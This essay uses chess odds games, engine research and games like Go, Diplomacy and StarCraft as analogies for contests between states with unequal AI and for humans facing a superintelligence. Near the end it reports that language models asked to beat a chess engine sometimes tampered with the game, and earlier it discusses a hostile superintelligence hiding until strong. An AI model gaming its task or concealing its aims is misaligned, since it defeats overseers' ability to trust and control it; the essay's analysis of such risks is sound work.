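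Schelling objected that enemies usually share some interests, above all in avoiding disaster, and he invented a version of chess to show this. As Tocchet describes it, a referee rolls a die before each new pair of moves if both players have a queen or knight across the centre line. On a one, the game ends and both players pay a fine that is worse than losing. The chance of disaster is 42% after three rolls and 52% after four. Skill doesn't affect the roll, so a strong player may give way to a weak one willing to leave a queen where it is. This makes the game much more like Fearon's auction in risk than like ordinary chess.

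### Can you predict the winner without predicting the moves?

A weak chess player can't predict Garry Kasparov's next move but can still be confident that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but can predict the destination. If the same is true of war, B could expect to lose to a far more capable A without knowing which weapon A would use, which would answer Fearon's "Calvinball" complaint.

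Chess ratings let us estimate a player's score against an opponent without predicting any moves. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 200 points gives 76%. The engine Stockfish has a rating of about 3700 and the human record is 2882, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*. That difference gives Stockfish an expected score of 99%.

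Sometimes the rules of a game are enough to prove that one player can avoid losing. In a variant of chess where each player makes two moves per turn, White can always get at least a draw. If Black had a strategy that always won, White could begin by moving a knight out and back. The board would be unchanged, but White would now be the second player and could use that same strategy. The players can't both win, so no such strategy exists. The proof doesn't show how White should play.

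Yudkowsky's argument works only if the passenger knows that the friend driving wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. For Kasparov, the evidence is his long record of playing the same game against similar opponents. There is no such record for wars between great powers in which one side had far better AI. The argument therefore applies best to narrower contests that people have already seen many times, such as finding flaws in software. It also supports only the prediction that a capable actor will get what it wants, so B would still need to know whether A wanted to dominate it.

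Even a well-supported prediction can fail if chance matters enough. Suppose the better player has a 55% chance of winning each round of a game. That player has an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. But two states are unlikely to fight over world dominance more than once or twice, and the better player's chance of winning a single round is only 55%.

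Skill also counts for less when an opponent can force a draw. A child who has learned noughts and crosses can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Chess is much harder, but games between evenly matched experts often end in draws too. All 12 slow games in the 2018 world championship were drawn, according to the technology site TechSpot, and faster games decided the title.

A weaker player can sometimes reach a draw by building a fortress, a position that the other side can't break into even with extra pieces. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* gives an example in which White is far ahead but Black can stay safe by moving the king back and forth. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White and detects the draw only when it searches far enough ahead for the game to end under the rule against playing 50 moves without progress.

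A secure second strike works somewhat like a fortress in chess, since A's larger economy and army don't help A overcome it. But a chess player can check every way into a fortress because the rules for moving pieces never change, while a state can check only the methods of attack it knows about.

A weaker player may also win by finding an unexpected flaw in a stronger opponent's play. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games of Go against a program that was much stronger than any human. He used a trick that researchers had found by training another program to beat it. Ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This is true most of the time, but Pelrine beat a program that would have easily beaten players much better than him.

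### Can material beat skill?

In chess, a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used this custom to ask how large an advantage in resources would make up for a huge disadvantage in intelligence. By titotal's own estimate, a rating of about 1100 gave a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish 14 in an even game. (A master is rated about 2200.)

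| Stockfish starts without | titotal's advantage in material | Result for titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 30% | Won 9 of 10 games |
| Two bishops | 18% | Won 2 of the 4 games described |
| A rook | 15% | Won once in about 50 games |
| A knight | 8% | Lost every game |

Against Stockfish, titotal tried to avoid large mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. With the traditional values of 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, titotal starts a game at queen odds with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, titotal has 27 points against 18, an advantage of 50%. Exchanges also leave Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

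The results don't follow the piece values exactly. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but an extra rook helped titotal much less, because a rook starts in a corner and often does little until late in the game. Until then, titotal was effectively playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time the extra rook was useful, most of the advantage had usually gone.

titotal was replying to a common argument that people can't expect to beat a superior opponent, and that the details of the fight therefore don't matter. Someone could have used the same reasoning to conclude that Stockfish would win without its queen, and would have been wrong. This is a fair reply to the general argument, but the amount of extra material that titotal needed depended heavily on the opponent.

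### An engine that expects mistakes

Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly. That is sensible in an even game, but without its queen Stockfish is losing against perfect play whatever it does. Suppose a safe move would win 10% of games against a particular human. A trap would win 80% of games if the human misses the one good reply, and none otherwise. If the human misses that reply half the time, the trap would win 40% of games. An engine that assumes perfect replies would still value the trap at zero and play the safe move.

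Lichess's *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between play that can't be exploited and play that exploits an opponent. Choosing at random can't be exploited, but it wins no more often against someone who always plays rock than against anyone else. A player who notices the habit can win every time by playing paper.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, now has versions that account for an opponent's mistakes. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary networks played badly with pieces missing and sometimes seemed to play as if the missing bishops were still there. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes how developers trained a new network on games at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr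 Lenderman in an unofficial match at knight odds, with 14 wins, two draws and two losses.

The way the engine searched was still a problem. An engine looks ahead by examining its own possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. The longer it searches, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, until it has found the answer to each of its own traps and stopped considering them. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposed a fixed limit on how much the engine studies the opponent's replies. Once it reaches the limit, it assumes the opponent will choose among them in the proportions found so far, while it continues to improve its own moves. The table gives the engine's win rate at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

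| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary method, extra thinking eventually made the engine worse at beating an imperfect opponent. With Joshi's, it kept helping.

The results against humans differ greatly from titotal's. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman reports a survey of blitz games (fast games, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move) from March and April 2025. To break even against Leela without its queen, a human needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 if Leela played White, or 2607 if it played Black. titotal's rating on the same scale was 1200.

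With smaller handicaps, almost no one can outscore a top engine in fast games. A commenter in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes how Leela frustrated Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, by avoiding exchanges. The commenter notes that a human with an extra queen can lose a piece and still be ahead, but the same mistake is very damaging with only an extra rook. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports games in which the engine gave up its queen and its opponents gave up a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 of these games at the slower of the available blitz speeds, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players, came out ahead. Even he lost more games than he won on his first day.

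These results contradict a forecast that had seemed safe. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reasoned that a pawn was worth about 200 rating points, so playing without a queen would reduce DeepMind's engine AlphaZero from about 3500 to 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it reliably. The forecast may have been right about AlphaZero, which hadn't trained for such games, but it greatly overestimated how much an extra queen generally helps against superhuman skill, at least in blitz.

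titotal's broader conclusion is still right, since some handicap defeats Leela too. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results for many combinations of missing pieces. A commenter there who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela after a handful of tries when it began without its bishops and knights. But nobody could have worked out from the games against Stockfish how large the handicap had to be. (The data probably make Leela look somewhat better than it is, because people tend to stop playing once they start winning, and because they copy its speed and rush their own moves.)

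This gives a state facing a rival with better AI a reason to distrust estimates of a safe margin that are based on what the rival's systems can do now. A system designed to exploit the state's habits might need far fewer resources than a general one. The state might also copy what works against Leela and leave itself fewer opportunities for mistakes. Chess players do this by exchanging pieces, and a government can do something similar by cutting its nuclear command system off from outside networks.

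### Time, numbers and competence

Extra time helps humans a great deal. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes a tournament in which Leela played without a rook and its opponents had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, the result expected of a player rated about 2320 in games without a handicap. In blitz against leading grandmasters, it had performed at about 2910 with the same handicap. Leela played quickly in both cases, so the extra time seems to have helped the humans by nearly 600 rating points, although the opponents were different.

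That somewhat supports proposals to slow AI development so that governments have time to respond. But winning was still hard even with time. All five winners played with at least 97% accuracy, by Lichess's measure, and some players who reached 90–92% still lost.

Larger numbers help less than one might expect when people pool skill. In Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a weak player proposes teaming up with a chess master because everybody has different strengths. The master declines because in "the smaller universe of chess" one player can simply be better than another. In 1999 Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet, with advice from several strong young players. Pooling material would help more, since two players who could put their pieces on one board would have two queens.

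B and C can pool soldiers and factories against A more easily than they can pool AI models. But Yudkowsky's chess master accepts that outside chess the weak player probably knows many things that he doesn't, so an alliance might do better in a contest that required many kinds of knowledge.

Extra material is also worth less to a player who can't use it well. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player rated roughly 2400, around international master level, 600 to one rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. Similarly, a government that can't use its money and weapons well gets little protection from having more of them.

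### Pieces that nobody has yet

At the start of an odds game, everyone can count both sides' pieces. Leela can replace its missing queen only by promoting a pawn. A state or an AI system that starts with few resources has more ways to gain them, so the advice to the stronger side is different.

Suppose A starts with 30 points of material and B with 39, as in titotal's games at queen odds, but A's material grows by 10% every turn. After three turns A has almost 40. B therefore can't play safely and wait for A to make a mistake, as it could in ordinary chess. It has to force exchanges at once, while they still favour it, for the same reason that a state might start a preventive war against a growing rival.

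A real opponent can also choose when the contest starts. A commenter on titotal's essay objects that a hostile superintelligence wouldn't announce itself while it was weak, so humans might never get to use their extra queen. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. But that side's initial disadvantage could be far greater than a missing queen. If people discovered an AI system early, it might have to face all their armed forces while depending on them for electricity. Both points are reasonable, and the chess results don't help to choose between them.

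The players in these experiments also had many chances to learn, whereas a state that loses its first real contest of this kind may not get another. titotal lost at rook odds dozens of times before winning once, and Xiong credited his success partly to many earlier games against the version of Leela that plays without a queen.

### When the rules change

The most famous change in the rules of chess made the queen powerful. The piece had been a counsellor, or vizier, that moved one square diagonally. From the middle of an empty board it could reach four squares, while the modern queen can reach 27. The change made much of what earlier experts knew useless. Fine, in *Players and Pawns*, dates it to between the twelfth and fifteenth centuries and notes that players today rarely study earlier games.

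Both players got the new queen, so neither gained an advantage. But the game became more dangerous for both, since a careless player could now lose within a few moves. Pawns also became more valuable, because one that crossed the board became a much stronger piece. Giving two rivals the same new weapon can likewise make surprise attacks more tempting without changing who is stronger.

A rule change that applies equally to everyone can still change who is ahead if the players have different assets. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev et al., 2020) examines nine small changes to the rules of chess. AlphaZero learned each version from scratch by playing against itself, and the paper then estimates how much each piece is worth. A queen was worth about 9.5 pawns under the normal rules but only about 5.9 if pawns could also move sideways.

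Suppose White has a queen, Black has seven extra pawns, and they are otherwise equal. Under the normal rules, White is ahead by about 2.5 pawns. If pawns can move sideways, Black is ahead by about 1.1 pawns, although neither player has gained or lost a piece. These are averages, and the exact position could matter more. Similarly, HMS *Dreadnought* made Britain's large lead in older battleships less valuable.

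New rules also reduce the value of what players have memorised. TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* describes freestyle chess, which randomises the starting position and makes prepared sequences of moves largely useless. This puts humans on a more equal footing with one another, but it seems to help the engine against them. Leela's developers estimate that a human needs about 100 more rating points to break even against it at knight or rook odds when the starting position is random. This rough estimate suggests that unfamiliar conditions favour whoever adapts best. AlphaZero could quickly learn a new set of rules by itself, whereas human players took generations to work out the modern game.

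In Monster Chess, only White gets the new power to move twice every turn, but it has just a king and four pawns against Black's full army. The white king can capture a protected piece with its first move and step back to safety with its second, before Black can reply. White is therefore much harder to beat than you would expect from its 4 points of material against Black's 39. If both players could move twice, White would quickly lose.

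The variant is useful because it shows how much acting faster can help, which ordinary chess leaves out. AI systems can already do many tasks much faster than people, and a military that used them well might complete several steps while its opponent was still deciding on one. But it would have to carry out those steps in the physical world, where moving ships and building factories takes time no matter how fast it plans.

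In Monster Chess, both players know from the start that White moves twice each turn. Suppose instead that in ordinary chess, Black believed White's queen still moved only one square diagonally. White could bring the queen across the board on its second move and give checkmate on its fourth. Black would have two moves to understand what had happened and find a defence. Real opponents can also break the rules. Palisade Research found in 2025 that language models asked to beat a chess engine sometimes tampered with the game instead.

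### Other games

Several popular games drop one or more of chess's assumptions. Tocchet compares Go, poker and *Diplomacy* with chess by how much the players know and how much risk and deception each game involves. The New Atlantis' *StarCraft as Statecraft* argues for a computer game in which both sides act at once.

| Game | How it differs from chess |
|---|---|
| Go | The board starts empty, pieces can appear almost anywhere, and territory matters more than captures |
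| Poker | Players hide their cards, and the deal is random |
| Diplomacy | Seven players make and break alliances |
| StarCraft | Both sides act continuously, see only part of the map, have different kinds of forces and build new ones |

Go differs least from chess because it is also played in turns by two fully informed players. Its main lesson is that strength can be built away from the centre. Tocchet notes that good players usually secure the edges of the board before fighting over the centre, and connects this with Mao Zedong's strategy of building bases in the countryside before attacking cities. In Go, a player can be building a winning position long before a decisive battle.

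*Diplomacy* is closest to the coalition models. Players control the great powers of 1900 Europe and win by holding more than half of the supply centres on the map. They negotiate before every turn, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. Skill at moving armies isn't enough, because competent opponents can combine against whoever gets ahead. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero finished in the top tenth of the players it met in an online league. That was impressive, but a chess engine is nearly certain to win against people. Part of the difference may come from the game itself, since six opponents can stop even an excellent player.

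Even *Diplomacy* starts with all its players. Tocchet points out that new players can enter a real war, as Persia did when its money helped Sparta defeat Athens.

*StarCraft* comes closest to a contest over rapidly changing capabilities. Each player starts with a headquarters and a few workers, who gather the resources to build everything else. More advanced units require a particular sequence of buildings and research, which players call the tech tree. A player who wants the powerful Battlecruisers has to spend a long time on preparations that do nothing to defend the base. An opponent whose scouts discover this can attack before the ships are ready. Many games end within five minutes because one player attacks early.

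StarCraft II players face much the same choices as A and B when A can build in secret and B can attack to prevent it. A player can also hedge by setting up the facilities for a weapon without building the weapon, then waiting to see what the opponent does. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, so hidden information and simultaneous action didn't stop it from winning.

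Every *StarCraft* player can look up the whole tech tree before the match, including what each unit does and what defeats it. Governments and companies that compete over AI have to discover what technologies are possible as they go, and one of them may develop something that the others don't know is possible.
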